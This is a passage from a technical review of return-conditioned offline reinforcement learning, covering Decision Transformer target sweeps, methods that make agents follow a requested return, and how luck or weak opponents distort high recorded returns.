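The two sweeps differed in design. The 2026 paper raised the target in steps of 100, from the return of random play to that of an expert, and ran 30 episodes at each step. That gives more than 120 targets in HalfCheetah, but two of the three datasets contain no expert play, so many of the targets are higher than any return in those datasets. The paper measures the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error.

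We can calculate this error for two simple agents. One scores exactly the target up to the Decision Transformer's published score, and earns that published score for any higher target. The other earns the published score whatever the target. Scores run from 0 for random play to 100 for an expert.

| HalfCheetah dataset | Published score | Error if it follows, then levels off | Error if flat | Measured error |
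|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium-replay (beginner to medium play) | 37 | 28.9 | 31.7 | 30.9 |
| Medium (one mediocre agent) | 43 | 24.8 | 29.7 | 29.2 |
| Medium-expert | 87 | 2.7 | 46.9 | 19.8 |

On the medium data, the measured error is what we would expect from an agent whose return doesn't change with the target. On the medium-expert data, the agent responds to the target, but imprecisely. On the medium-replay data, which Chen and colleagues also used, the error is consistent with either behavior.

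Tanaka and colleagues measured an average error of only 7.2 for the Decision Transformer with targets inside the range of the medium-replay data. The achieved return probably follows the target within the range of recorded returns and flattens above it. The plot of a sweep should therefore mark the highest recorded return, with errors below and above it reported separately.

### Two gridworlds

Very small games show why a curve may follow the target at some points and not at others. In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph trained a one-layer Decision Transformer to cross a grid of randomly moving obstacles. Reaching the goal earns up to 1, and slower routes earn less. Hitting a wall or an obstacle earns −1 and ends the game.

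The curve was S-shaped, accurate at −1, at 0 and near 1, but wrong in between. The training data contains no returns between −1 and 0, because no game can end with a return in that range. Low positive returns are possible, but they require the agent to reach the goal after a precise number of steps, and the recordings contain few examples of this.

The network learned something closer to three separate behaviours than to a continuous scale of skill. With a target return of −1, it avoided the goal but not the obstacles. With a target of 0, it avoided both and survived until time ran out. With a target of 0.9, it avoided the obstacles and went to the goal.

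Joseph's follow-up, *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of a GridWorld Agent-Simulator (Part 1 of N)*, used a memory task. The agent sees a ball or a key at the start, walks down a corridor and must turn towards the matching object. The larger network learned the difference between success and failure, but not the link between the target return and the time taken, so a developer could choose whether the agent succeeded but not how quickly.

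### Why agents ignore the target

Tanaka and colleagues blame the transformer's attention mechanism. When the network processes a state, it gives each earlier token a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and uses them to average the tokens' contents. If the states get nearly all the weight, little information about the target reaches the part of the network that chooses the action.

The test used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot. In the first layer, states received most of the attention and returns very little. During play, the remaining target fell in an almost straight line and ended far below zero, whatever the starting target. The robot did not slow down after earning the target return.

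This supports the explanation, but it covers only one layer and one robot. A token with a small attention weight can still have a large effect if its contents are large. In Joseph's gridworld, low attention to the target was part of playing well. One attention head attended less to the target whenever something stood in front of the agent, which helped stop the agent from walking into obstacles. Joseph offers this analysis as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence.

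The training data may also explain why play doesn't change with the target. Tanaka and colleagues found that some agents earned the same return at every target, and suspect that the networks had overfitted to the returns that dominate the recordings. If one mediocre player produced all the games, the returns are nearly identical and barely help predict the next action. The target can also be redundant if the history already shows how good the player is.

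On the medium HalfCheetah data, the new design that forces the network to use the target had an average error of 36.3, barely lower than the Decision Transformer's 36.9. Making better use of the target can't help much if the target is only weakly related to behaviour in the training data.

### Making agents follow the target

The Return-Aligned Decision Transformer removes the returns from the main sequence and reintroduces them in two ways. First, each state and action attends to a separate list of returns, so all the attention weight in that operation goes to the returns. Second, the return at each time step rescales and shifts the state and action from the same step.

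Tanaka and colleagues removed each part in turn. The table gives the remaining error as a share of the Decision Transformer's.

| Version | Breakout | Pong | Qbert | Seaquest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both parts | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.49 |
| Separate attention only | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.24 | 0.81 |
| Rescaling only | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.24 | 0.95 |

Separate attention accounted for most of the effect in Pong, while Seaquest needed both parts. In Breakout and Qbert, either part alone was nearly enough. Rescaling doesn't depend on attention weights, so those two games probably just needed some direct route from the target to the action. In a speed test on a simulated robot, the new design took 28% longer to train.

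The second remedy works during play. Pei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Double Check My Desired Return*, present a system called Doctor, which also learns to estimate the value of an action, meaning the return that should follow it. At each step, the software does the following:

1. Draw several returns from a narrow band around the target.
2. Predict an action for each one.
3. Estimate the value of each action.
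4. Carry out the action whose value is closest to the target.

The agent followed the target poorly with only two draws and improved as the number of draws rose towards 300. Removing the value check raised the average error from 16.2 to 26.2 for HalfCheetah, from 10.4 to 12.9 for Hopper and from 12.0 to 28.6 for Walker. Each decision took 0.013 seconds, compared with 0.010 for the Decision Transformer.

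Pei and colleagues also removed the best recordings of Hopper and Walker and then requested returns above the best that remained. Doctor still achieved close to the requested return when the request was somewhat above that level, while the Decision Transformer was accurate only at returns that many recordings had reached.

In a simulated medical task, the Decision Transformer's behavior barely changed when the target rose from 40% to 80% of the highest recorded return. Doctor chose more aggressive treatment at the higher target, with better results but more adverse events.

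Doctor's value estimates work less well when the target is low, because they approximate the return from an action followed by the best play in the data. Suppose the agent can still earn 80, and a clumsy move would reduce that to 75. If the target is 40, the clumsy move's value is closer to the target. The agent could keep playing badly until it could earn only 40, and then play well. Drawing candidates from near the target limits this problem, but low targets remain harder to hit. In a maze, targets of 80, 40 and 10 produced returns of 80.2, 46.9 and 37.8.

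*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* changes the training instead. Its method, Q-Align, raises or lowers the target at random and penalizes the network only when the estimated value of the chosen action moves in the opposite direction. The table gives the average root-mean-square error over nine walking and running datasets.

| Agent | Average error |
|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | 21.4 |
| Return-Aligned Decision Transformer | 18.6 |
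| Q-Align | 9.0 |
| Two methods that push towards the most valuable action | 32.8 and 34.2 |

The last row shows that an agent can play well but follow the target poorly. Those two methods score well when the target is high, but an agent that always scored 50 would have a lower error, about 28.9.

Q-Align's error is low because it can reach high scores and follows the target almost perfectly up to them. In HalfCheetah, it reached scores of 57, 65 and 99 on the three datasets, well above the Decision Transformer's. An agent that followed the target exactly up to those scores and then levelled off would have errors of 16.2, 11.8 and about 0.1. Q-Align's measured errors were only slightly higher, at 17.8, 12.4 and 1.2.

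The results also weaken the attention explanation. Q-Align adds a small extra layer to the attention mechanism. Without that layer, the network is a standard Decision Transformer with a different training objective, and its average errors were 13.4, 14.2 and 10.7 on the three types of dataset. From the published figures, the ordinary Decision Transformer's averages are 20.3, 25.3 and 18.5. Standard attention can therefore carry much more information about the target than it does after ordinary training.

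Only the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer has Atari results. Doctor and Q-Align may work there too, but both depend on accurate value estimates, which are harder to learn from screens than from a robot's joint positions.

### Targets far above the usual return

Other research studies agents that continue to learn from their own games after training on recordings. In principle, these agents can recover from a target that is too high. *Reinforcement Learning Gradients as Vitamin for Online Finetuning Decision Transformers* (Yan, Schwing and Wang, 2024) shows how this recovery can fail.

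One example is a game with a single move, a number a between −1 and 1. The reward is (a + 1)² if a is zero or less and 1 − 2a otherwise, so the best move is 0, which earns 1. All the recorded moves are close to −1 or 1 and earn little. When the target return is 1, the network has no example of how to earn it, so it picks a move that earns little and adds another low-return example to the data.

The network has learned how the action changes with the return, but improving its play would require learning how the return changes with the action. A method that estimates the value of each move can learn this, because the reward rises slightly as the move shifts towards 0 from either end. In the experiment, such a method soon found the peak and the return-conditioned agent did not.

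Yan and colleagues also use an existing mathematical bound on how far an agent can fall short of its target, given unlimited training data:

target − average return ≤ ε × (1/α + 2) × H²

Here ε is the chance that the game departs from its usual outcome at a given step, H is the number of steps, and α is the probability that recorded play earns exactly the target. The middle factor is 22 if one recorded game in 20 earned the target, and 1,002 if one in 1,000 did.

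They then show that 1/α grows quickly with the target, because returns far above the average must be rare, or the average would be higher. For targets above the best recorded return, and under assumptions about how returns are distributed, 1/α grows at least as fast as the square of the target when returns are discrete, and at least as fast as the target to the power of 1.5 when they are continuous.

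The formula doesn't establish Yan and colleagues' conclusion that the actual return must fall as the target rises. It limits how large the shortfall can be, and a looser limit doesn't make the shortfall larger. But the guarantee does become worthless for very high targets, so a developer can't count on the actual return levelling off instead of falling.

Yan and colleagues' remedy adds a training signal from value estimates. Over 12 datasets of simulated robots, the average final score was 88.4 with the signal and 55.1 without it. The gap was largest after training on random play. In HalfCheetah, the score ended at 59.4 with the signal and stayed near 2 without it. This comparison doesn't vary the target, so it shows the benefit of value estimates, not the harm done by a high target. Yan and colleagues also tried raising the target slowly, but that didn't solve the problem, so the missing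 information about better actions may matter more than the size of the target.

### Choosing a target from a sweep

The highest average score in a sweep is partly due to luck. Suppose seven targets are equally good, scores vary from game to game with a standard deviation of 30 points, and each target gets ten episodes. Each average then has a standard error of 30/√10, or about 9.5 points. The highest of the seven averages will, on average, be about 1.35 standard errors above the true value, which makes that target look about 13 points better than it is.

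| Number of targets | 10 episodes each | 100 episodes each |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8.0 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 12.8 | 4.1 |
| 20 | 17.7 | 5.6 |

A developer should retest the target with the best average on new episodes and report only the new average. The runner-up, or the target already in use, should get the same number of new episodes. If episode returns have a standard deviation of 30 points, each target needs about 72 episodes for a 10-point difference between averages to be twice its standard error.

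The shape of the curve also helps in choosing a target. If targets of 50, 60 and 70 all score well, and 110 scores slightly higher but the targets around it don't, 60 is the safer choice because the results at 50 and 70 support it. A peak may also appear in only one trained network. In Qbert, the standard error in Tanaka and colleagues' sweep was three quarters of the average error, so three training runs gave very different results. A target chosen on one network needs to be tested again after retraining.

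Picking a winner in each of many games builds the same bias into every game, and averaging over the games doesn't remove it.

### Playing at a set level

A sweep can also be read backwards, from the score a developer wants to the target that produces it. This makes it possible to ask for game points even if the agent counts only scoring events. Suppose a Breakout sweep gives these averages:

| Target (bricks) | Score (points) |
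|---|---|
| 20 | 60 |
| 40 | 140 |
| 60 | 260 |

For an opponent that averages 200 points, the developer looks halfway between the last two rows and requests 50 bricks. The developer then runs new games at that target to check the estimate.

This works only where the curve rises. If it is flat, no target produces weaker play. If it rises and then falls, two targets give the same average, and the lower one is better because it lies closer to the recorded games. If the curve jumps, as in the gridworlds, the agent may not be able to play at the levels in between. Switching between a high and a low target from game to game would give the right average, but the opponent would be too strong in some games and too weak in others.

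*Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number* used backward reading to make the running robot hold a given speed. The networks had learned from ordinary running, where moving faster earns more. The researchers tried 40 targets each for the slowest and fastest speeds and kept the best. For speeds in between, they interpolated linearly between those two targets. The score was the negative of the total speed error over 200 steps, minus a small penalty for effort. Q-Align scored −142, while the Decision Transformer scored −765 and the Return-Aligned Decision Transformer −755. With 5 trials instead of 40, Q-Align still scored −159. Using two measured points works only if the curve is close to a straight line.

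A low score can also come from very different kinds of play. With a target of 0, the agent in the memory task walked down the corridor as usual, then used the clue to turn to the wrong object. It had learned from a skilled player whose moves were sometimes made very random, but it didn't play like a beginner when it made that choice. In HalfCheetah, Q-Align ran more slowly when the target was lower. At low targets, a version of Q-Align that stopped updating its value estimates often fell over in the first few steps and earned almost nothing.

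An opponent that loses on purpose or fails early in the game may have the right average score and still be no fun to play against. A developer building weaker opponents should watch some games at each level as well as measure the scores.

### Live play in offline comparisons

Every sweep requires playing the real game. Testing seven targets on three networks, with ten episodes each, takes 210 games. This takes little compute on an Atari simulator, but it gives the agent access to the game that offline comparisons are meant to exclude. Chen and colleagues call imitating the best X% of the data unrealistic because the best X can only be found by playing the game. The same objection applies to a target chosen by testing several multiples of the best recorded return.

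The problem also affects products, because checking that a target produces the intended strength takes live play. Tanaka and colleagues advise against using half-trained networks as weaker opponents, partly because the live play needed to measure their strength is often impractical.

A fair comparison can set every target by a rule that uses only the recordings. Or it can allow live trials, report how many there were, and give the competing methods the same number to tune their settings.

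A developer can check the target's effect without live play by taking recorded screens, changing only the target, and comparing the action probabilities. In one situation in the memory task, no single action was clearly most likely at a target of 0.9, but at a target of 0 the network turned towards the wrong object with a probability of 88%. If the probabilities hardly change on any screen, the curve is almost certainly flat and a full sweep isn't worth running. If they do change, the developer still needs live play to find out whether the score changes too.

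## Games where luck or an opponent decides the score

A high return in the recordings can come from a lucky event or a weak opponent instead of good play. An agent conditioned on such a return copies the actions that preceded it but can't copy the luck, so a higher target can make play worse.

### A gamble and a safe move

In an invented game with a single decision, the safe move always scores 5. The gamble scores 10 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so it averages 1. The recordings contain both moves equally often.

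Every recorded game that returned 10 used the gamble, so an agent given a target of 10 always gambles and averages 1. If the target is 5, it always plays safe and averages 5. Behaviour cloning, which ignores returns, chooses each move half the time and averages 3, which is better than requesting the best recorded return.

The high-return tilt has the same weakness. In these recordings, 45% of games return 0, 50% return 5 and 5% return 10. With κ = 10 and the 120-point range that Lee and colleagues used, the weights for these returns are 1, 1.52 and 2.30. The safe move's total weight is 0.5 × 1.52 = 0.76, and the gamble's is 0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 2.30 = 0.57. The agent therefore plays safe 57% of the time and averages about 3.3.

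Scaling the tilt to this game's 10-point range makes it much stronger. The weights become 1, 148 and 22,026, and the average falls to about 1.25. The table gives κ on the 10-point scale, where Lee and colleagues' setting corresponds to 0.83.

| κ | Chance of playing safe | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (imitation) | 50% | 3.0 |
| 0.83 | 57% | 3.3 |
| 2.2 | 62.5% | 3.5 |
| 4.4 | 50% | 3.0 |
| 10 | 6% | 1.25 |

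A weak tilt helps because it makes the agent less likely to target a return of 0, which only the gamble produces. A stronger tilt mostly favours a target of 10. No value of κ gives an average return above 3.5.

Other ways of choosing a high target also fail here. Taking the largest of 128 sampled returns almost always gives a target of 10. An expectile estimate happens to give exactly 5 at a level of 0.9, but at 0.99 it gives 8.8, which neither move can produce.

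### A better chance of 10 and a worse average

*Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) proves that imitating successful games never lowers the chance of success, provided that the network learns the probabilities exactly. The gamble is consistent with this, since requesting 10 doubles the chance of scoring 10 from 5% to 10%. The average score falls because scoring 10 isn't the real aim. Russo warns that defining success by a return threshold carries this risk.

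In a game with only wins and losses, success and the real aim are the same. Requesting a win then can't do worse than imitation, as long as the network is accurate and the odds and the opponent stay the same. The gain may be tiny, though. For a single decision, Russo's result gives:

relative improvement = (standard deviation of the moves' success rates / mean success rate)²

Suppose two equally common moves succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Requesting success raises the success rate from 50% to 50.005%, while always choosing the better move would raise it to 50.5%.

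### When return conditioning works

Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues (2022), in *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?*, derived the bound on the shortfall that Yan and colleagues later used. It has three conditions:

- Each action nearly always has the same result.
- The recordings contain the requested return often enough.
- The target falls by each reward the agent receives.

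If the game has no randomness after the start, an ideal network plays optimally when the target is the best achievable return and that return appears in the recordings.

The bound shows why 10 is a poor target in the gamble. The chance of an unusual result, ε, is 0.1, and the game has one step. Recorded play earns 10 in 5% of games, so the bound on the shortfall is 0.1 × (1/0.05 + 2) = 2.2 times the maximum score of 10, or 22 points. Because this is more than the maximum score, it guarantees nothing. For a target of 5, which recorded play earns in half of games, the bound is 4 points.

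Changing the target doesn't always solve the problem. In another of Brandfonbrener and colleagues' examples, with ε set to 0.1, a good move wins 90% of the time but appears in only 10% of recordings, while a bad move wins 10% of the time and appears in the rest. Wins with each move therefore make up 9% of all recordings, so an agent that requests a win picks each move half the time and wins 50% of its games. That is better than the 18% it would win by imitation, but worse than the 90% it would win by always playing the good move. The only other target is a loss, and requesting it makes play worse.

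Missing data can cause failure even in games without luck. Brandfonbrener and colleagues describe a game of H steps in which only returns above H/2 indicate the better opening move. Fewer than one recorded game in 10^(H/2) earns such a return, which for 20 steps means fewer than one in ten billion.

In another experiment, a simulated point had to reach a goal surrounded by a ring of negative rewards. The recordings were random walks, which usually spent longer in the ring than at the goal, so positive returns were rare. The return-conditioned agents never learned to earn a positive return. They did well when the reward rose gradually towards the goal, because many recordings then had informative returns.

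### Replacing returns with group averages

*You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) uses a gambling game with three moves, each equally common in the recordings. The safe move always returns 1. One gamble returns 1 or −6 and the other returns 5 or −15, each with even odds. The table shows what an ideal return-conditioned agent would do.

| Target | Moves chosen | Average return |
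|---|---|---|
| 5 | second gamble | −5 |
| 1 | safe move two thirds of the time, first gamble one third | −0.17 |
| −6 | first gamble | −2.5 |
| −15 | second gamble | −5 |

No target makes the agent always play safe, and more recordings would not help. Even the best target, 1, fails because a lucky gamble has the same return as the safe move.

Paster and colleagues attribute the problem to selecting games by return, which distorts the odds. Among games that returned 5, for example, the second gamble always wins. They prove that an agent can reliably achieve a goal only if knowing that a recorded game reached the goal doesn't help predict how the game responded to an action.

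Their method, ESPER, replaces each return with the average for a group of similar games:

1. One network assigns each recorded game to a group. Training rewards it if the group helps predict the player's actions and penalises it if the group helps predict the game's random events.
2. A second network learns the average return of each group.
3. An ordinary return-conditioned agent trains with these averages as its labels.

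In the invented gamble, the groups would be the safe games, which average 5, and the gambles, which average 1, so the highest label would also be the best target.

Paster and colleagues also tested two larger games. In Connect Four, the opponent played perfectly, except that it had a 20% chance of not placing a piece in the rightmost column when it should. Half the recordings came from a strong player and half from a player that always used that column, a strategy that relies on the opponent not blocking. The other game was 2048, again with a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The table gives the best average return among the targets tried. Conservative Q-learning learns action values and has no target.

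| Game | Decision Transformer | Conservative Q-learning | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 or about 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

The paper's results table lists 0.80 for the Decision Transformer in Connect Four, but the text gives a maximum of 0.2, or a win rate of 60%. A simpler return-conditioned network averaged 0.24, which supports the lower figure. ESPER is ahead either way, but whether the Decision Transformer beat conservative Q-learning depends on which figure is correct.

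In 2048, increasing the data from 5% to all 5 million steps did not improve the Decision Transformer. Changing ESPER's target moved the win rate between about 30% and 80%. ESPER's labels matched the average results of the players who produced the recordings, so they also show which targets are realistic.

ESPER needs a network that predicts the game's next state well, which may be difficult with Atari screens. Its results also depend on the grouping it produces. In games without randomness, its labels should reduce to ordinary returns. It scored an average of 64 on nine datasets of simulated robots, compared with 63 for the Decision Transformer.

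*Dichotomy of Control* (2022) takes a related approach where the agent learns to request only the part of the future that it controls. It also did better than return conditioning in highly random environments, but it doesn't solve the problem of combining the best parts of several recordings.

### Checking the expected return of each action

*Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) keeps the original returns and adds a critic, a second network that estimates the average and spread of the returns that follow an action. Training still rewards the agent for matching the recorded action, but also penalises it when the expected return of its own action is far from the requested return. A setting can make the penalty larger when the expected return is too low.

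In one example, one move has a 1% chance of returning 100 and otherwise returns 0, while another always returns 10. An ordinary return-conditioned agent with a target of 100 chooses the first move. The critic estimates that move's expected return as 1, so the second move's return of 10 is closer to the target.

They tested this on a game with the same structure as Brandfonbrener and colleagues' example, in which good and bad moves account for equal numbers of recorded wins. The Decision Transformer and behaviour cloning did poorly, while the critic-guided agent nearly matched the best possible result. So a high target can work when training takes average results into account.

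On simulated robots, the critic-guided agent also followed its target more closely. Its average score over nine walking and running datasets was 82.4, versus 77.7 for the Decision Transformer, but most of the gain came from a single dataset for the one-legged robot. These simulations have almost no randomness, so the improvement is weak evidence of how well the agent handles luck.

### Wins against weak opponents

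A weak opponent affects the score in a similar way to luck, but the agent may not face a weak opponent at test time. *Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer* (Tang, Marques and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two opening moves. Both can return 6 if the opponent replies poorly, but after the opponent's best reply, the first returns 0 and the second returns 1.

In the recorded games, the opponent replied at random. An agent given a target return of 6 may choose either opening. ESPER's group averages favour the first opening because it did better against random replies, so ESPER also fails if the next opponent is stronger.

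The Adversarially Robust Decision Transformer labels each move with its worst-case return:

label of a move = lowest value, over the opponent's recorded replies, of (reward + highest label among the agent's next moves)

Two networks learn these values by expectile regression. One uses a level of 0.01 to approximate the lowest value, and the other uses 0.99 to approximate the highest. An ordinary Decision Transformer then trains on the new labels. In the example, the first opening gets a label of 0 and the second gets 1, so an agent given a high target chooses the second.

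Tang and colleagues tested the method in Connect Four against opponents that played a given share of their moves perfectly and the rest at random. A win was worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. The target return was always 1, and the recordings mixed weak and strong play.

| Opponent's share of perfect moves | Decision Transformer | ESPER | Adversarially Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
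| 50% | −0.28 | 0.00 | 0.11 |
| 70% | −0.57 | −0.42 | 0.02 |
| 100% | −1.00 | −0.98 | −1.00 |

Worst-case labels helped most against the 70% opponent. Against the 50% opponent, their lead over ESPER was smaller than the variation between runs. All three agents lost almost every game to a perfect opponent, even though they always moved first and the first player can force a win. The labels can include only replies that appear in the recordings, which may not contain enough strong play.

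An agent can also be too cautious. Against an opponent that played at random half the time, lowering the expectile level raised the score at first and then reduced it. Tang and colleagues suggest using the level to adjust how cautious the agent is.

They also tried giving the ordinary Decision Transformer the best worst-case return as its target. This worked in the game with two openings but failed in Paster and colleagues' gambling game, where a target of 1 still matches both the safe move and a gamble.

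Luck can also distort worst-case labels. *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Games via Sequence Modeling* (Tang, Cheng and Kumar, 2025) describes a game in which two moves always return 8. A third move, after the opponent's best reply, leads to a best payoff of 5 with 90% probability and 15 with 10%. Its true worst-case average is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, but the 2024 method can overrate the move because of the rare 15. The new method averages over random events before taking the opponent's most damaging reply, so it correctly labels the third move 6 and the other two 8. It had the best worst-case results on average across five small invented games, but the paper has no tests on larger ones.

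### A pricing game with a known optimum

*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* compares return-conditioned agents with the optimal strategy in a pricing game with random demand. The agent has 20 periods to sell a shop's 30 perishable items and chooses one of ten prices in each period. The game is small enough to solve exactly.

| Method | Share of the optimal return |
|---|---|
| Simple return-conditioned network | 97.0% |
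| Behaviour cloning | 96.8% |
| Decision Transformer | 96.3% |
| Three cautious methods that learn action values | 91.8–92.6% |

According to the survey's text, both return-conditioned agents outperform imitation, but in its table the Decision Transformer does worse than imitation. The simple network's lead is about one standard error. The recorded prices were already sensible, so requesting a high return could improve on them very little.

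The survey then made the recorded prices more random. With 90% random prices, both return-conditioned agents fell to 86%, while behaviour cloning stayed at 95% or above. The target was about 184, close to what optimal play earns on average. The survey attributes the drop to how few recordings supported that target. Luck may also have contributed, because a seller who sets prices at random needs unusually high demand to earn that much.

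### Signs of lucky scores

A developer can look for several signs in the recordings before choosing a target:

- **Different results from the same move.** The gamble returns 0 or 10 from the same position. This sign is not conclusive, because the players' later decisions can also cause the difference.
- **A best score far above every group average.** In the invented game, the best return is 10, but the higher of the two moves' averages is 5.
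- **Returns that help predict random events.** The developer can train one network to predict the next screen from the play so far and another that also receives the final return. If the second predicts better, the returns contain information about luck. This is the most direct test, because it follows from Paster and colleagues' proof.
- **Top scores that practised players rarely earn.** If the recorded player learned to avoid the gamble, most scores of 10 will come from early games. Tatematsu and Wachi's counts for Amidar show a similar pattern, with the highest returns less common late in training than middling ones.
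- **Wins only against weak opponents.** The developer can compare the returns of the same moves against opponents of different strengths.

If these signs appear, the highest average score among groups of games is a safer target than the best single score. The groups should be based on something other than the return, such as the opening move, the player or the stage of training. Averaging the best five games doesn't remove luck, because in the invented game all five would be winning gambles. For recordings of an agent in training, a developer could use the highest average over a long stretch of consecutive games.

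Lowering the target isn't enough if good and bad moves have the same return. The developer then needs new labels or a critic. Testing a range of targets can show whether the average score falls as the target rises, but only if the test includes the same randomness or opponents as real use.

### Why Atari hides the problem

The original Atari test software has no randomness of its own. As *Is Deep Reinforcement Learning Really Superhuman on Atari?* (2019) explains, the same actions always lead to the same states, so a program can score highly by memorising a good sequence. An agent that escapes by luck in one game will escape again if it repeats every action exactly. Paster and colleagues argue that such benchmarks hide the weakness of return conditioning.

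*Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) proposed sticky actions, which give each step a 25% chance of repeating the previous action instead of the new one. A trick that requires ten changes of action to all take effect immediately therefore works only 5.6% of the time (0.75^10). In Qbert, a repeated jump can carry the player off the edge of the pyramid, so a route along the edge becomes risky.

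*Dopamine* (2018) found that sticky actions usually lowered the scores of two ordinary learning agents but did not change their ranking. Sticky actions may still change the ranking of different targets for a return-conditioned agent, because a high target may lead the agent to take the risky routes that sticky actions disrupt.

Lee and colleagues tested without sticky actions, so their Atari scores don't show how well the tilt works when luck affects the outcome. A developer could run the same trained agent at several values of κ, with sticky actions on and off. If the best κ is lower with sticky actions on, the advantage of the stronger tilt depended on events that the agent could repeat only in a predictable game.

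Luck can still affect the score when a game's randomness is turned off. Wang and colleagues point out that an agent's own errors can have the same effect as a random environment. An agent that samples its actions, as Lee and colleagues' does, may fail to reproduce a precisely timed sequence even when the game is fully predictable.
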